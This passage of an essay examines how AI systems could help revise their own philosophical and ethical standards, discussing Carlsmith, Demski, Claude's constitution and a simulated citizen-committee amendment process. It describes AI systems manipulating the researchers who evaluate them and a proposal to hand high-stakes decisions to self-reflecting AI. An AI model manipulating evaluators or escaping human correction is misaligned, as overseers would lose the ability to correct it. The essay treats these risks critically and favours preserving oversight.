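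Developers could try to fix this by running Newcomb's problem as an experiment. A program that reads other programs' code could play the predictor, and the programs that take one box would end up much richer. But defenders of causal decision theory already accept this. They say the predictor rewards irrational people, and that once the boxes are filled, anyone still does better by taking both. To judge decision theories by the winnings, developers would first have to assume that a decision theory is good if its followers end up rich, which is a large part of what philosophers disagree about. This mistake may be the harder one to detect, because the experiment produces a clear number.

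Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Agreement between the ladder and Shulman's plan would be stronger evidence than agreement between two ladders, because the two methods can have different faults, a biased grader and an irrelevant exam. The evidence would be weaker if both sets of systems had learned philosophy from the same books.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

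Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his January 2026 essay in a personal capacity, starts with how people extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People agree that brainwashing is manipulation but are less sure about an emotional speech. An AI system that can predict how people will react to everything it tells them will face much stranger cases. Carlsmith suspects that some of these, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer, so he aims for what he calls "human-like philosophy", the kind people would endorse on reflection.

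Carlsmith divides the problem into capability, which means being good at this kind of philosophy, and disposition, which means actually doing it. A system could have the capability without the disposition, just as a translator may know how an author would have phrased a sentence and still prefer her own version. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, so he thinks disposition is the main difficulty.

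In Carlsmith's gradual procedure, developers first build systems that follow instructions and don't seize power. This doesn't take subtle philosophy, since hardly anyone needs a theory to see that killing everybody is wrong. Developers then train systems on examples of people reasoning well about new kinds of cases they meet in practice. The best human judges evaluate the results, later with AI assistance. Developers also let systems reflect on their principles, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting to see where they end up. Carlsmith admits that developers can't leave the problem of manipulation to the later stages, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

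In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubted that people can evaluate philosophy safely once a much more capable system is trying to earn their approval. Dai also thought that systems might look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. Dai argued that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, since people disagree so much. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce the whole range, and Dai found neither acceptable. Another commenter warned against defining human-like philosophy to include reflective equilibrium, because that method might be a mistake.

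Carlsmith's partial answer in the essay is that developers need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path. That is reasonable as long as later steps can still correct earlier ones. The weakest point seems to be the target, which is what people would endorse on reflection. That may depend on which arguments they hear first and how those arguments are presented. In Carlsmith's example, a system can tell that a person will give different answers depending on how it explains a case. It can't ask her what counts as manipulation without first choosing an explanation. Even a well-meaning system could therefore influence the reflection that is supposed to set its standard.

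### Feedback that can be wrong at every level

In the ladder, a grade is final, and in Shulman's plan, the answer key is final. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski set out an agenda called learning normativity, in which no kind of feedback is final. People teach a system norms that they can't fully state and don't always apply correctly. They comment on its answers, on how it reached them and on how it should interpret their comments, and the system treats all these comments as evidence that may be mistaken.

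For example, a philosopher gives a low mark to an essay in favour of taking one box. A month later she remarks that she has been too hard on arguments that appeal to winnings. The system then gives less weight to the earlier mark. If she later decides that her remark was an overreaction, the system can revise the weight again. Under the ladder, the first mark would already have shaped the next generation of graders.

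The difficulty is in combining the feedback. How far a remark about marking should change the marks depends on assumptions the system begins with. People can comment on those assumptions too, but the system still needs some way to respond to their comments. A fault in the feedback at every level would also survive, as it did with the cook's three thermometers. If the philosopher and all her advisers misunderstand what makes a decision rational, their remarks about her marking will reflect the same misunderstanding. Demski's agenda describes what a good learner would have to be able to do, but a working method would still have to deal with these problems.

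### Who may approve a change?

Whichever procedure produces a new standard, somebody has to decide whether to adopt it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "secondary rules" for the rules that govern such decisions in law. They determine how people recognise, change and apply primary rules, which tell people what to do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares secondary rules with "meta-principles" that would tell an AI model when a higher principle overrides an ordinary one. It suggests that these meta-principles should protect minority rights, but acknowledges that nobody is sure how to build them into a model.

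Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, so it already has to decide what standards they should follow. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls it a "living document", consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and asked earlier versions of Claude for input. The models therefore help to draft the standards for their successors, but Anthropic publishes the text and trains the models on it. The constitution also forbids Claude to undermine human oversight of AI, so a Claude model may argue for a different standard but may not impose it.

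Models' feedback on a document is more useful when they object than when they approve. A model trained to accept one version will probably approve of a similar one, so its approval is weak evidence that the new version is good, just as meeting its own standards is weak evidence that a method is sound. If the model finds a fault despite that training, Anthropic has a better reason to reexamine the document.

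Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, criticise how Claude's constitution has developed. The 2023 version took principles from outside sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 version argues for its values directly, and its parts depend on one another more, so outsiders can't easily adopt some without the rest. They consider the document illegitimate because it loosens the connection between Claude's values and the people who use Claude. Their concern about who gets a say is reasonable. But as philosophy, a stated argument seems better than a principle taken from Apple's terms of service, because people can examine the argument and find its mistakes.

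Their own proposal is for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would be relatively fixed, while citizens and developers could revise the rest. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- Settled provisions are those that people accept after discussion.
- Contested provisions are those on which people still disagree in good faith. The constitution prints the minority's wording next to the majority's, with equal standing.
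- Underdetermined provisions deliberately leave a matter open, to be decided when the model is in use.

A committee would rule on all changes. Printing the minority's wording is a good idea for any inquiry that might be wrong, because the next revision then has an alternative ready. But a provision counts as contested only if a group, not just individuals, disagrees about it. That rule keeps cranks' objections out of the document, but it would also have excluded Alonzo Church, who showed on his own that Ayer's criterion counted every statement as meaningful.

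Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 citizens and 25 developers. The process resisted attack in at least 95% of runs until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. However, the simulation assumes that every developer is honest. If all the citizens are malicious, the 25 on the committee cast about 24 votes for a harmful provision and the developers add about 4 by mistake, enough to pass it. When developers hold three-quarters of the seats, the attack fails. The protection therefore comes largely from developers who are assumed to be honest, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers more seats leaves citizens with less power.

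An AI system might eventually approve its own changes. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether people should be able to reclaim those decisions. That ability matters a great deal if the tests can miss the kinds of error that Newcomb's problem reveals, because people may then still be able to correct a bad way of reflecting. Otherwise only the system could correct it, and it would be using the faulty method to do so.

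### What fixed parts protect and preserve

In the simulation, about one in five newly settled provisions becomes part of a core that nobody can reopen. This does little harm there because each honest member judges a provision correctly 85% of the time and members err independently. On average, only 7 or 8 members of an honest committee of 50 would vote the wrong way on a harmful provision, so a wrong majority is almost impossible. Real committees, however, share assumptions, and if a shared blind spot affected one core provision in 20, a core of 100 provisions would contain 5 permanent errors. The simulation also fixes whether each provision is harmful, so none can become harmful as circumstances change. Beltoft and colleagues note that in practice people might still want to review the core, at least its wording.

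Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, present a model from Google DeepMind in which circumstances do change. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a record of the person's values and pulls the person towards that record. Meanwhile, the values that would suit society best keep moving. If we leave out chance and the influence of friends, the equations imply that a person's values eventually trail the best ones by

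*v*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*

Here *v* is how far the best values move in each step, *w* is how quickly people learn from experience, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If *v* is 1 and *w* is 0.1, people without assistants trail the best values by 10 units. With an assistant whose *α* is 0.2, people trail by 20 units if *λ* is 0.2 and by 110 if *λ* is 0.02. If the assistant never updates its record, the gap keeps growing.

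Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. But their model defines the best values as those that suit the present environment. By that definition, a person who kept her old values while her society became crueller would be falling behind. They acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. A fixed commitment can preserve an old mistake or something true that everybody else is about to abandon, and nobody can tell which from how far it differs from the values that suit the present environment.

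It therefore matters which standards people prevent a system from revising. A decision theory would be a bad choice, since philosophers disagree about which one is right and the available tests could miss an error. A ban on undermining human oversight is a better choice because it doesn't depend on the answer to Newcomb's problem and leaves people able to correct other mistakes. The drawback is that if a system reaches a better view than its overseers, it can only try to convince them. If they listen, the correction is only delayed, but if they never do, their errors will persist for as long as they oversee the system.

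It also matters who can change a fixed part. Claude may not set aside the ban on undermining oversight, but Anthropic can rewrite it in the next version. This makes a mistake in the ban less likely to become permanent, but it also makes Claude's firmest commitment only as secure as Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic could reduce that dependence by requiring outside approval for changes, but the outsiders would need standards for deciding what to approve, and people would need some way to correct those standards too.
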